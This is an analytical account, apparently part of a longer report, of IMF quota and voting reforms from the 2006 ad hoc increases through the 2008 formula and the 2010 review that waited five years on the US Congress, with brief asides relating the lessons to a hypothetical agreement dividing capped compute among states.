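The Governors voted by 18 September, during the IMF's annual meetings in Singapore. The IMF (2006) announced that members with 90.6 percent of the total votes were in favour, above the required 85 percent. The United States must have voted yes, since the other members together had only about 83 percent.

Twenty-three of the 184 members voted against the proposal, according to Central Banking's *Singapore notes*. The IMF did not name them, according to AP's *IMF agrees to increase China's voting power* (2006). Brazil's finance minister confirmed that Brazil voted against it, and Dawn's *Pakistan backs IMF's reform proposals* also listed India and Argentina as opponents. Before the count, these three countries and Egypt had called the proposal "clearly unacceptable" in a joint statement and asked for the process to stop, according to GlobalMarkets' *New front emerges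 on IMF reform vote*. The four had about 4.7 percent of the votes, so they would have needed members with more than another 10 percent to block the proposal.

India's finance minister, P. Chidambaram, supported the four increases themselves in his *Statement by the Hon. P. Chidambaram* (2006), and said he would support one for any underrepresented country. He objected to a first stage based on what he called a "hopelessly flawed formula". He said some developing countries would have to give up share, when the overrepresented countries should be the ones to do so. He wanted the new formula, the realignment of quotas and the increase in basic votes in one package.

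India's claim to be underrepresented was open to dispute. It held 1.95 percent of quotas, while the formulas then in use gave it a calculated share of 1.21 percent. Its quota share also exceeded its share of world GDP at market exchange rates. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt likewise held more than their calculated shares. At the meetings, India proposed a formula using GDP adjusted for differences in the cost of living, which gives poorer countries more weight. Its complaint about being passed over therefore depended on members accepting a different formula.

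The critics' losses were also small. India, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt together gave up less than a tenth of a percentage point of quota share. The G7 countries gave up about 0.8 points, nearly half of the total loss.

Brazil was more worried about the next stage of reform. In *Statement by Guido Mantega* (2006), its finance minister said he had been willing to support a small increase as a first step towards deeper reform. But the resolution called for a formula that gave GDP much more weight, which could entitle the largest rich economies to more quota. The United States, for example, had a share of world GDP 1.75 times its quota share. The resolution also gave openness an important role, and Mantega thought this would favour rich countries too, particularly those that traded with each other in a common currency.

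Mantega said that a group of advanced economies, which he did not name, had enough votes to block any change and had indicated that they would not accept a smaller share. He argued that if the rich countries kept their shares and the reform protected the poorest countries, any further gain for some emerging economies could come only from other middle-income countries. Those countries did not have the votes to stop it. This argument was stronger than the complaint about the first four increases because it did not depend on any particular formula.

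In the *Communiqué of the Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four* (2006), G24 ministers welcomed the four increases but thought the package did too little for developing countries as a group. An adviser told Dawn that Pakistan voted in favour because its government considered a step in the right direction better than none. Peer Steinbrück, Germany's finance minister, called the outcome a "very good result" although he considered Germany underrepresented too, according to DW's *Germany Supports IMF Reforms But Harbors Concerns* (2006).

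### The two-year programme

De Rato's answer to the critics was that they mostly agreed with him about the first step. At a press conference the day before the result, he said that all of them supported the four increases, protection for low-income countries and a review of the formula, according to the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Conference* (2006). Their reservations concerned discussions that had yet to take place. The resolution set out what those discussions should produce by the annual meetings of 2008:

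- a simpler and more transparent formula, due by the annual meetings of 2007 or, at the latest, by spring 2008
- a second round of ad hoc increases based on the new formula, for a wider group of countries
- an amendment to the Articles that would at least double basic votes and then keep them at a constant proportion of all votes
- more staff for directors who represented many countries, and possibly a second deputy for each of them.

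The Governors also undertook to consider using increases in later general reviews to bring quotas closer to members' weight in the world economy.

The commitment on basic votes was partly a concession to African governments. The promise of "at least doubling" was added because they had objected to an earlier draft, according to Third World Network. The resolution also gave low-income countries some security by barring any second-round increase from taking effect before the amendment on basic votes.

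Countries hoping for a larger quota in the second round had much less security. The Governors asked the Executive Board for proposals by certain dates, but any new quotas would again need 85 percent of the votes. The resolution set no penalty for missing the dates, and the first four countries would keep their increases whatever happened. The Board's report suggested only that large advanced economies "may be willing to consider forgoing" increases the new formula gave them. Mantega said just one had responded favourably. Chidambaram said India would hold the IMF's management and the countries that had voted in favour to their promises.

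The doubts were reasonable, since talks on a new formula seemed close to stalling by October 2007, according to Brookings' *Reform of Quota and Voting Shares in the International Monetary Fund*. But the members agreed on a formula the following year.

### What the ad hoc increases could and could not do

The increases were quick by the IMF's standards. Ministers asked de Rato for proposals in April 2006, the Executive Board sent its report to the Governors on 31 August, and voting ended less than three weeks later. Each of the four countries then had 30 days to consent and pay, unless the Board extended the period. Japan, by comparison, had waited more than two years after the Governors' vote for the larger share it won in 1990.

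Much of the time saved came from needing consent only from members whose quotas were changing. No other member's quota was changing, so the United States did not have to consent and the increases did not have to wait for Congress. The Governors also set no collective threshold for consent, so a delay in Turkey, for instance, could not hold up China's increase. A compute agreement could presumably use the same procedure only if its members were willing to let the cap rise slightly.

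The increases were also too small to threaten any member's veto. The voting share of the United States fell from 17.03 to about 16.7 percent. To push it below 15 percent, the Governors would have had to raise total quotas by about 14 percent, nearly eight times the actual increase, without raising the United States' quota.

Closing the four countries' gaps completely would have taken an increase of about 5.5 percent of total quotas, or SDR 11.8 billion, and the United States would still have had just over 16 percent of the votes, enough to keep its veto. The veto therefore does not explain why the Board approved only a third of that increase. IMF staff had written in June that the size of the increase depended on how much dilution the other members would accept and on preserving the incentive for deeper reform. Presumably China and Korea would have had less reason to press for a second stage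 if the first had given them their full shares under the formula.

The 2006 increase narrowed the gap between China's quota share and its calculated share from 2.22 percentage points to about 1.47. Its new quota share of 3.72 percent was still less than three-quarters of its calculated share, which IMF staff had based on data through 2004. Three more rounds that each closed the same proportion of the remaining gap would have left about a fifth of the original gap. Even that assumes China's calculated share would stay at 5.2 percent while its economy grew much faster than most others.

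## The 2008 formula and its blended measure of GDP

In March 2008 the Executive Board agreed on the simpler quota formula that the Governors had asked for in Singapore. It was the first new formula in more than 25 years, and the IMF still uses it. On its own it would have moved quotas towards the largest rich economies, so the Board added a list of exceptions and used the formula and exceptions together to distribute one round of quota increases. Since then the IMF has mostly used the formula to measure how far members' actual quota shares are from their calculated shares. China's shortfall is now more than three times what it was under the 2008 package.

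### The formula and its variables

A member's calculated quota share is

(0.50Y + 0.30O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95

The IMF then rescales the results so that all members' shares add up to 100 percent. Each variable is the member's share of the world total, as the IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008) sets out:

- Y is GDP, averaged over three years.
- O is openness, the sum of what a country receives from abroad and pays abroad for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
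- V is variability, the standard deviation of a country's foreign receipts and net capital flows from a three-year trend over thirteen years.
- R is official reserves, averaged over twelve months. They include foreign currency, gold, SDRs and the member's reserve position in the IMF.

Like the 1944 formula, the 2008 formula combines indicators of a country's ability to contribute with an indicator of its possible need to borrow.

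The GDP variable is 60 percent GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in prices between countries. A haircut in Dhaka costs far less than one in Zurich, so it adds less to world GDP at market rates, but at PPP the two count about the same. In the overall formula, GDP at market rates has a weight of 30 percent and GDP at PPP has a weight of 20 percent.

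The choice between market exchange rates and PPP changes countries' shares of world output a good deal. In the mid-2000s, France and Britain together produced 9.6 percent of world output at market rates, and China and India produced 6.9 percent. At PPP, their shares were 7.0 and 13.8 percent, respectively. These figures come from *Reform of IMF Quota Shares and Voting Shares* (2008), the economist Ralph Bryant's critical assessment of the package.

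PPP still favours most poorer countries. Colodenco and colleagues found that 142 of 190 members are larger at PPP than at market rates. The combined share of Asia's emerging and developing economies, excluding China, doubles at PPP. The Board justified the blend by arguing that market rates were more relevant to the IMF's financial operations, and that PPP was relevant to its other activities because it captures the volume of goods and services an economy produces.

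### What the exponent does

The exponent of 0.95, which the IMF calls a compression factor, narrows the gap between the shares of large and small members. Raising a fraction between zero and one to the power 0.95 makes it larger, and the smallest fractions grow the most in proportion. The IMF then divides each result by the total so that the shares again sum to 100 percent, which leaves the largest members with smaller shares than they had before compression.

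Bryant calculated the voting shares that the formula would have produced in 2008 without compression. His figures, converted to quota shares, give the United States about 21.0 percent, compared with 18.99 percent in the IMF's calculation with compression. The IMF must therefore have divided by a total of about 1.2. The same divisor can be used to work back to Ethiopia's share before compression.

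| Member | Before compression (percent) | Raised to the power 0.95 (percent) | After rescaling (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.0 | 22.7 | 19.0 |
| Ethiopia | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.047 |

Compression cut the United States' calculated share by about a tenth and raised Ethiopia's by about a quarter. Only the seven members with calculated shares above the break-even point of roughly 2.8 percent lost share. Compression never changes the order of members, which probably made it easier for governments that cared about rank to accept.

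### China's calculated share

In IMF data through 2022, China had 18.3 percent of world GDP at market rates, 19.1 percent at PPP, and 26.4 percent of world reserves. Its calculated quota share was 14.61 percent. If the divisor is still about 1.2, China's weighted sum before compression was about 16 percent. GDP and reserves account for 10.6 points of that, which leaves about 5.4 for openness and variability together.

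| Variable | China's share of world total (percent) | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market rates | 18.3 | 0.30 | 5.5 |
| GDP at PPP | 19.1 | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| Reserves | 26.4 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Openness and variability | about 12 | 0.45 | about 5.4 |
| Sum before compression | | 1.00 | about 16.0 |
| After compression and rescaling | | | 14.6 |

GDP supplies more than half of the total. The blend now makes little difference to China, because its shares of world GDP by the two measures are so close. A formula that used only PPP for GDP would add just a quarter of a point to its total. China would gain much more from a higher weight for GDP of either kind, since its share of world GDP is well above its average share of openness and variability.

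### The bargaining over the weights

India had asked for a PPP-based formula at the Singapore meetings, but the argument was older. In *A Critique of the Cooper Report*, Buira (2001) had questioned why a group of experts led by Richard Cooper of Harvard rejected PPP for the formula it proposed to the IMF.

The rich countries had a lot to lose from a greater weight on PPP. According to Bryant's earlier Brookings paper of January 2008, the G7 had 63 percent of world GDP at market rates in the mid-2000s but only 42 to 46 percent at PPP. Moving ten percent of the blend from market rates to PPP would have lowered the G7's calculated share by roughly one percentage point before compression.

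The range of 42 to 46 percent reflects a change in the data in the middle of the talks. In December 2007 the World Bank published new price surveys that sharply lowered its estimates of Chinese and Indian output at PPP. The combined share of China, India, Korea, Brazil and Mexico fell from about 27 to 21 percent of the world total. This can't have helped those who wanted more weight for PPP, and Bryant wrote that its inclusion at any weight had been in doubt only months before the agreement. (Staff at the IMF concluded in 2014 that the quality of PPP data was broadly comparable to that of the formula's other data.)

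Openness had wider support. By July 2003, according to the IMF, directors broadly agreed on a formula of at most four variables, including openness, but they disagreed about how to measure it. The formula counts the full value of everything that crosses a country's border, however little of that value the country produced. If a Belgian factory buys $90 of parts abroad and sells the finished machine abroad for $100, it adds $10 to Belgium's GDP and $190 to its openness. The formula also counts a shipment from Germany to France, which share a currency, but not one from Texas to California.

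Small trading economies benefit most from this. According to Colodenco and colleagues, openness accounts for 70 percent of Luxembourg's calculated share and more than 60 percent of Ireland's and Malta's, while GDP accounts for only 5 percent of Luxembourg's. Outside Europe, Singapore had a calculated share of 1.20 percent in 2010 but only 0.36 percent of blended GDP, according to the IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010).

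European governments were the strongest supporters of the compromise under discussion in January 2008, and Bryant suspected that EU pressure explained why IMF staff kept counting trade within the euro area. But the new formula gave small European economies smaller shares than the old formulas had. Belgium's calculated share fell from 2.27 to 1.50 percent and Luxembourg's from 1.37 to 0.62, though the 30 percent weight for openness limited their losses.

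Variability is harder to justify by its stated purpose. The IMF included it to reflect a member's possible need for loans, but its own later studies found no link between the two, as Colodenco and colleagues report. Countries' shares of variability are also so similar to their shares of openness that the formula partly counts the same thing twice. Variability does help some of the poorest regions, though. It makes up 21 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's calculated share before compression, well above its 15 percent weight.

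The Board added compression to moderate the role of size. Compression shifted a few percentage points of calculated share from the largest members, mostly the United States, to nearly everyone else. Directors disagreed about how long compression and PPP should stay in the formula, so they included both for 20 years and agreed to review them then.

### The package of 2008

The Board proposed increases for 54 members, equal to about 9.55 percent of total quotas. Together with the 2006 increases, these were to raise total quotas by 11.5 percent. A member qualified if its actual share was below its calculated share under the new formula. As in 2006, the Board started by closing the same proportion of every gap. This would still have given too much to rich countries, so the Board made three exceptions.

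Six rich members gave up part of their increases: Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg and the United States (IMF, 2008). The United States took only enough to keep its voting share at 16.73 percent. The Board also guaranteed some underrepresented emerging and developing economies a quota at least 40 percent above its level before the Singapore vote. To qualify, a country's share of world GDP at PPP had to be more than 75 percent above its old quota share. China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey would each get at least 15 percent on top of their 2006 increases.

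| Member | Calculated share, old formulas | Calculated share, new formula | Quota share before | Quota share after | Voting share before | Voting share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.28 | 18.99 | 17.08 | 17.67 | 16.73 | 16.73 |
| Japan | 7.01 | 8.03 | 6.12 | 6.56 | 6.00 | 6.23 |
| China | 6.14 | 6.39 | 3.72 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 3.81 |
| Britain | 5.24 | 4.43 | 4.94 | 4.51 | 4.84 | 4.29 |
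| India | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 2.44 | 1.88 | 2.34 |
| Brazil | 1.07 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.72 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.03 | 0.84 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.16 | 2.80 |
| Ethiopia | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

(All figures are percentages from the Board's report, and "before" means after the 2006 increases.)

India's case shows how much the exceptions mattered. India was overrepresented under the old formulas, which had undercut its complaint in 2006. The new formula gave it a calculated share of 2.00 percent, barely above the 1.95 percent it had held before the Singapore vote but enough to qualify for an increase. The 40 percent minimum raised its actual share to 2.44 percent, well above the calculated one. Brazil also ended up slightly above its calculated share. China was by far the furthest below its calculated share, but it gained less than 0.3 percentage points and still had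 under two-thirds of that share.

Bryant thought it was no coincidence that the 40 percent minimum benefited China, Korea, Turkey, India, Brazil, Vietnam and Mexico, because he believed they could have blocked the package together. The seven held only about 10.4 percent of the votes, so they would have needed allies with nearly 5 percent more. His explanation is still plausible if other developing countries would have voted with them.

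The package also tripled basic votes, from 250 to 750 per member, and fixed their share of all votes at its present level. This raised the voting shares of many countries that got no new quota, and 135 of the 185 members gained voting share overall. Emerging and developing countries gained 2.7 percentage points of voting share but only 1.1 points of quota share, so basic votes supplied more than half of their voting gain. Because of the tripling, the United States needed a 13 percent larger quota just to keep the same share of the votes.

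Governors of 175 countries, with 92.93 percent of the votes, approved the package on 28 April 2008, according to the IMF (2008). The Singapore resolution required the new quotas to wait for the amendment on basic votes, and the package took effect only in 2011.

### Was a weak deal better than none?

In the January 2008 paper, Bryant argued that a temporary failure would be better than the deal then taking shape. He expected the members to be stuck with the formula for a long time. The exceptions applied only once, and the next review would start from the same formula and again offer more quota to countries that had just given some up. He also thought any agreement would relieve governments of the pressure to do better.

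He wanted a formula that gave some weight to population and more to PPP. It would measure openness and variability as ratios, such as trade relative to GDP, to avoid counting a country's size twice. He saw little chance of agreement on such a formula by April, so he preferred to let the talks fail and start again.

When the Board approved the package anyway, Bryant published figures to support his criticism. The formula alone would have raised the combined voting share of 36 high-income members by 3.4 percentage points, whereas the package lowered it by 2.2. The first figure overstates the problem somewhat because it leaves out both compression and the extra basic votes. Even with compression, though, the formula gave the G7 47.6 percent of quotas, more than the 46.0 percent they had held before the Singapore vote. Bryant's other main complaint was that governments had refused to discuss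 Europe's large number of seats on the Executive Board.

Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the IMF's managing director, agreed that the package was not enough but said that rebuilding the Fund's legitimacy would have been impossible without it. Guido Mantega, who had criticised the 2006 increases on Brazil's behalf, called the outcome "a victory for developing countries". Bryant considered the tripling of basic votes a significant reform and welcomed the inclusion of PPP in the formula. Small and poor members would have lost both, at least for a while, if the talks had failed. New talks would also have needed the votes of the same governments that had just refused a better formula.

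Bryant was right that the formula would last. The IMF reviewed it between August 2011 and January 2013, according to its list of quota papers, but left it unchanged. He was too pessimistic about the timing of a further realignment, which the Governors approved in December 2010, though a global financial crisis had intervened.

He also wrote that the formula could not adequately reflect changes in the world economy. Calculated shares have changed a great deal, however. Between the 2008 figures and those based on data through 2022, China's share rose from 6.4 to 14.6 percent and the United States' fell from 19.0 to 14.8 percent. A better formula might have tracked the changes more fairly, but the larger problem has been that actual quotas did not follow the calculated shares.

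### The gap between calculated and actual shares

These are the calculated shares on data through 2022, beside the quota shares that members hold.

| Member | Quota share (percent) | Calculated share (percent) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.40 | 14.61 | +8.21 |
| India | 2.75 | 3.64 | +0.89 |
| France | 4.23 | 2.93 | −1.30 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 4.34 | −2.13 |
| United States | 17.43 | 14.78 | −2.65 |

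The gaps come from Colodenco and colleagues. The calculated shares of India and France are the two countries' quota shares adjusted by those gaps. The IMF (2025) has since updated the data through 2023, so the latest figures will differ a little.

China's quota share has more than doubled since before the Singapore vote, but its gap below China's calculated share has grown from 2.2 percentage points then to 2.4 after the 2008 package and 8.2 on these figures. The quota share is now 44 percent of the calculated share, down from 57 percent in 2006. For 142 of the 190 members, the two shares are within a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

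In 2008 the formula showed the United States and Japan as underrepresented, and both gave up increases. They now have the two largest surpluses over their calculated shares. If members applied the formula in full today, the United States, which helped to adopt it, would lose its veto.

The main lesson is that a formula that only guides negotiations can measure a gap without closing it. The IMF recalculates every member's share each year, but no quota changes as a result. In the 2008 package, members made a binding rule only for the basic votes, about a twentieth of the total, and left the rest to negotiation. Whenever quotas grow, the number of basic votes rises automatically to keep their proportion of the total constant, and no IMF body has to approve the change or can prevent it.

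Bryant had proposed something closer to a binding rule for quotas too. Under his by-law, no member's negotiated share could differ from its calculated share by more than a set percentage at a general review. That would have narrowed what governments could agree on, but they could still have avoided the limit by not agreeing to any change, since the 85 percent rule and each member's right to refuse a new quota would have remained.

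States dividing capped compute would presumably face the same choice between an advisory formula and a binding one. A large holder might accept a binding formula while the result was favourable. But the experience of the United States and Japan suggests that this may not last, and a cautious government would probably take that into account.

### Simulations of other formulas

Colodenco and colleagues, who work with Boston University's Global Development Policy Center, also calculated how voting shares would change if the members redistributed all quotas by formula. Under the present formula, China's share would rise to 13.84 percent and the United States' would fall to 13.99 percent, so neither would have a veto.

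Many poor countries would also lose share. Latin America and the Caribbean would drop from 7.9 to 6.5 percent of quotas, and sub-Saharan Africa from 3.5 to 2.7. Of the 48 members with the lowest income per person, 21 would lose share and only seven would gain. Luxembourg and Ireland would each gain about 0.4 percentage points, largely because of their openness. Emerging and developing countries other than China would together lose a quarter of a percentage point. A government that wants more votes for developing countries therefore has reason to hesitate before asking the IMF to simply follow its formula.

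The researchers then tested 17 alternatives and kept only those they considered politically feasible, meaning that the United States and Europe would keep their vetoes and China would not gain one. This ruled out several obvious reforms. Dropping variability, for example, gave GDP enough weight to put China above 15 percent of the votes. To prevent that, they removed reserves, where China's share is largest, and strengthened the compression. Like Mikesell in 1944, they adjusted the formula to fit limits set in advance, though they did so openly.

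Their report recommends two formulas. Both give GDP a weight of 85 percent, up from 50. The first gives the remaining 15 percent to openness, splits the GDP blend evenly between market rates and PPP, and has an exponent of 0.905. The second gives the remaining 15 percent to variability, measures 45 percent of the GDP blend at PPP, and has an exponent of 0.903. The table gives the quota shares that would result if members redistributed all quotas.

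| Member or group | Quota share now | Present formula | GDP and openness | GDP and variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43 | 14.78 | 15.98 | 15.87 |
| China | 6.40 | 14.61 | 14.84 | 14.82 |
| Euro area and Britain | 26.48 | 22.07 | 19.57 | 18.60 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 4.34 | 4.13 | 4.18 |
| Emerging and developing Asia without China | 6.58 | 9.05 | 10.74 | 10.47 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.92 | 6.46 | 7.17 | 7.38 |
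| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.53 | 2.72 | 3.31 | 3.55 |
| Poorest quarter of members | 3.44 | 2.85 | 3.76 | 3.97 |

Compared with the present formula, both alternatives would help the United States and the poorest members and hurt Europe. The United States and Europe therefore have opposing interests in which formula is chosen, even though both would lose from realignment under any of the three. Colodenco and colleagues doubt that members would agree to remove openness, because members reaffirmed its importance in the Fifteenth Review.

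With variability in the formula, the United States would have 15.03 percent of the votes, just above the 15 percent threshold for its veto. Two other formulas on the researchers' shortlist, including the one that gave the poorest members the most, would put it below 15 percent once basic votes were included.

Raising basic votes would help small countries without changing the formula. If basic votes made up 11 percent of the total, about the same as in the IMF's early years, the vote share of emerging and developing countries other than China would rise from 34.7 to 37.3 percent. The United States would keep its veto, with 15.57 percent. But China's share would fall to 5.75 percent, which would widen the largest gap.

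All the formula simulations assume a complete redistribution of quotas. A more realistic test is to distribute only new quotas by the present formula. If the Governors had done this with the whole 50 percent increase they approved in 2023, China's quota share would have risen to about 9.1 percent. The United States would have had about 15.7 percent of the votes, still enough for a veto. With current calculated shares, total quotas would have to grow by about 150 percent under this method before the US vote share fell below 15 percent.

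## The 2010 reform and its five-year wait for the US Congress

In December 2010 the Governors approved the Fourteenth Review, which doubled total quotas and made China the third-largest member. The US government had helped shape the deal and voted for it. But the new quotas could not take effect until Congress agreed, which took five years.

### What the members agreed

The Executive Board backed the package on 5 November 2010. When voting closed on 15 December, Governors holding 95.32 percent of the votes had approved it, according to the IMF (2010). The package would double total quotas from SDR 238.4 billion to SDR 476.8 billion.

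The quota shares below come from *IMF Reforms*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress. The last column is calculated from those shares and the doubling of total quotas.

| Member | Quota share before (percent) | Quota share after (percent) | Increase in quota (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.69 | 17.40 | 97 |
| Japan | 6.56 | 6.46 | 97 |
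| China | 4.00 | 6.39 | 220 |
| Germany | 6.12 | 5.58 | 83 |
| Britain | 4.51 | 4.23 | 88 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.93 | 2.10 | 43 |
| India | 2.44 | 2.75 | 125 |
| Belgium | 1.93 | 1.34 | 39 |
| South Korea | 1.41 | 1.80 | 155 |

China moved up from sixth place, India from eleventh to eighth and Brazil from fourteenth to tenth. According to the IMF, its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, told journalists that the ten largest shareholders were now the ten largest economies, and in the right order. He was right about which countries were in the top ten but wrong about their order. By 2013 China's economy was nearly twice the size of Japan's at market exchange rates, but its agreed quota was still slightly smaller than Japan's.

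The IMF announced that more than 6 percent of quota shares would move to "dynamic" emerging and developing countries. A table in IMF (2010), published in November, shows that emerging and developing countries as a whole gained only 2.8 percentage points, so the other 3.2 points came from the rest of that group. Saudi Arabia alone lost 0.8 points, and Africa's combined share fell from 4.9 to 4.4 percent. Guido Mantega of Brazil had warned in 2006 that some emerging economies would gain at the expense of others. This was true of about half of the shift, and Brazil was among the countries that gained. The Board protected the poorest members' combined voting share, which stayed at 4.5 percent.

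Europe also gave up less voting share than the announcement suggested. Officials said European countries would hand over about 3 percent of voting shares, according to The Korea Times' *G20 agrees to avoid currency war, settles IMF reform* (2010). In the IMF's table, the European Union's voting share falls by 1.5 percentage points, from 30.9 to 29.4 percent, and some members, such as Spain, gain share.

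The 2010 reform was a large realignment by the IMF's standards. The IMF calculated that the reform closed about 56 percent of the gaps between actual and calculated quota shares, slightly more than the half that a purely selective doubling would have closed.

### How crisis lending made the doubling cheap

The 2008 financial crisis gave governments a reason to want a bigger IMF. In April 2009 the ministers who guide its work asked the Executive Board to finish the Fourteenth Review two years early, by January 2011. That October they set a target of moving at least 5 percent of quota shares to dynamic emerging and developing countries.

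Governments had already committed much of the money by then, mostly as credit lines. In 2009 the US Congress approved about $108 billion in new commitments to the IMF, primarily through the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB). The 2010 package converted part of these credit lines into quotas. Once the new quotas were in force, the IMF cut the NAB from SDR 370 billion to SDR 182 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Annual Report on Lending, Surveillance, and Technical Assistance Policies* (2016). Quotas and the NAB together grew by only 8 percent, from about SDR 608 billion to SDR 659 billion.

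The reform would not change the total US financial commitment to the IMF. The US quota would rise from about $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion, and its commitment to the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) would fall from $95.9 billion to $39.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015).

This made a large realignment easier to accept, because governments that preferred a small IMF could double quotas without giving it much more to lend.

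The doubling also softened the loss for members whose share fell. Belgium gave up almost a third of its quota share, but its quota still rose by 39 percent. If total quotas had grown by only 10 percent, reducing Belgium's share by as much would have meant cutting its quota by about a quarter, which the other members could not have done without its consent.

Members whose quota share fell did not lose access to loans. In February 2016 the IMF's Board lowered the normal annual borrowing limit from 200 to 145 percent of quota, and the cumulative limit in proportion. It chose these figures so that no member's limit would fall in SDRs. A country whose quota had doubled could borrow 45 percent more than before, and Saudi Arabia, whose quota rose 43 percent, could borrow about 4 percent more.

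### The G20 and the European seats

Governments settled the terms in the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies that had led the response to the crisis. Its finance ministers met in Gyeongju, South Korea, in October 2010, and their communiqué contained the doubling of quotas, the shift of over 6 percent in quota shares, the cut in the NAB and the transfer of two European seats on the Executive Board. The IMF's Board adopted the same terms two weeks later.

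European governments conceded the seats, which they had refused even to discuss in 2008, because the United States was threatening to shrink the Board. Brookings' *An unexpected agenda item at the next IMF annual meetings* explained that the Articles provided for 20 directors and that the Board had 24 only because the Governors had approved the extra four. That approval required 85 percent of the votes and had to be renewed. In August 2010 the United States refused to renew it, so the Board would drop to 20 seats at the end of October unless the United States reversed its decision.

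The threat was a risky way to help emerging economies. The Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the IMF and the World Bank, reported in *IMF boardroom crisis* (2010) that Brazil, India, Argentina and Rwanda held the four seats with the smallest voting shares. Brazil's director, Paulo Nogueira Batista, called the situation a "fully-fledged, possibly unprecedented crisis". But the threat put pressure mainly on the Europeans, who held nine seats and were most to blame. They gave way within about two months.

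But their promise was political. The Governors' resolution only "takes note" of the commitments to give up two European seats and to keep a Board of 24. The Articles still set the number of directors at 20 and require 85 percent of the votes to change it, so the United States could make the same threat again before a later election.

European governments began to regroup in November 2012, before they were obliged to. Belgium and the Netherlands merged their seats, and Austria took over the one Belgium had left and planned to rotate it among Turkey, the Czech Republic and Hungary. Switzerland planned to rotate its seat with Poland. A rotating seat is worth less to an emerging economy than a permanent one, so it is debatable whether these changes amounted to two whole seats.

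### How the package came to depend on Congress

The IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas and Reform of the Executive Board* (2010), the resolution that the Governors approved, set three conditions for any quota to change:

- Members with at least 70 percent of quotas had to consent to their increases.
- The 2008 amendment on basic votes had to be in force, which happened in March 2011.
- A new amendment, known as the Board Reform Amendment, also had to be in force.

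The United States could not have blocked the increases under the first condition. By early 2015, 163 members with 80.17 percent of quotas had consented without it.

The obstacle was the third condition, acceptance of the Board Reform Amendment. The amendment ended the five largest members' right to appoint their own directors and required every director to be elected. This had no practical effect on the United States, which has enough votes to elect a director by itself. But an amendment needs acceptance by three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes. The United States then held 16.75 percent, so the other members, with 83.25 percent, could not pass the amendment without it.

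The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* bars the president and anyone else from consenting to a change in the US quota, or accepting an amendment to the IMF's Articles, unless Congress authorises it by law. The same provision does not restrict how the US governor votes on an IMF quota resolution, although it requires authorisation from Congress even to vote for a World Bank capital increase that raises the US contribution. The Obama administration could therefore vote for the IMF package in 2010 without knowing whether Congress would let it take effect.

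Congress had little reason to approve only half of the package. Nothing would take effect if it authorised the larger US quota but not the amendment. If it accepted the amendment but refused the quota, the other members' increases would go ahead and the US quota share would fall to just under 10 percent, ending the American veto. The Congressional Research Service thought it extremely unlikely that any administration would agree to that.

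Tying the quotas to an amendment protected the United States from dilution as effectively as the 85 percent consent threshold had in the Eleventh Review.

### Five years of missed dates

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | The Governors approve the package, and members promise their best efforts to complete it by October 2012. |
| October 2012 | The target date passes while Congress is in recess for elections. |
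| January 2014 | The target date for the next quota review passes. By then, 141 members with 76.1 percent of the total have accepted the amendment. |
| Spring 2014 | The Senate's version of a Ukraine aid bill includes the reform, but Congress drops it before passage. |
| December 2014 | Congress leaves the reform out of the budget for fiscal 2015. |
| 18 December 2015 | Congress passes the reform as part of the budget for fiscal 2016, and President Obama signs it. |
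| 26 January 2016 | The Board Reform Amendment takes effect, and members can pay for their new quotas. |

At first, Congress shared responsibility for the delay with other IMF members and the US administration. The Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF governance reform* (2012) blamed Congress for the missed date in October 2012. But that June, according to the IMF, acceptances were only about two-thirds of the way to the 85 percent threshold, and American acceptance would have raised the total to only roughly 73 percent. The administration had also been slow to press its case. It had lobbied Congress for a bill but did not formally request the reform in a budget until the one for fiscal 2014.

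By January 2014, the reform clearly depended on the United States. US acceptance would have brought the total to about 93 percent of voting power, and no number of further acceptances from other members would have been enough without it.

Some opponents in Congress doubted that emerging economies supported the IMF's existing norms and disliked giving them more votes. Others were angry about the use of IMF money in the eurozone, and in 2011 members of both chambers introduced bills to take back the commitments Congress had made in 2009.

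The best argument against the reform was that it weakened US control over the money. The IMF can draw on the NAB only after lenders with 85 percent of the commitments agree, which gave the United States a veto. It needs only a simple majority of the Executive Board to lend quota money. Moving $56.7 billion from the NAB to the US quota therefore meant giving up a veto over how the IMF used that money. Losing the veto probably mattered little, since the United States had never lost money on its quota.

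The other members looked for a way to proceed without Congress. In December 2014 Christine Lagarde, by then the managing director, said that she had expressed her disappointment to the US authorities and that the IMF would turn to alternatives. The next month, the Executive Board proposed that the Governors aim to agree on interim steps by 30 June 2015, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 15/20* (2015).

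Two options were under discussion. The first was to separate the quota increase from the amendment. The United States would then have lost its veto if Congress still did nothing, and the American governor could have voted the change down. The second was to give ad hoc increases to a few underrepresented countries. Like the 2006 increases, these would not have needed action by Congress. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2015 that most experts expected an ad hoc increase, but members had adopted neither option by the time Congress acted.

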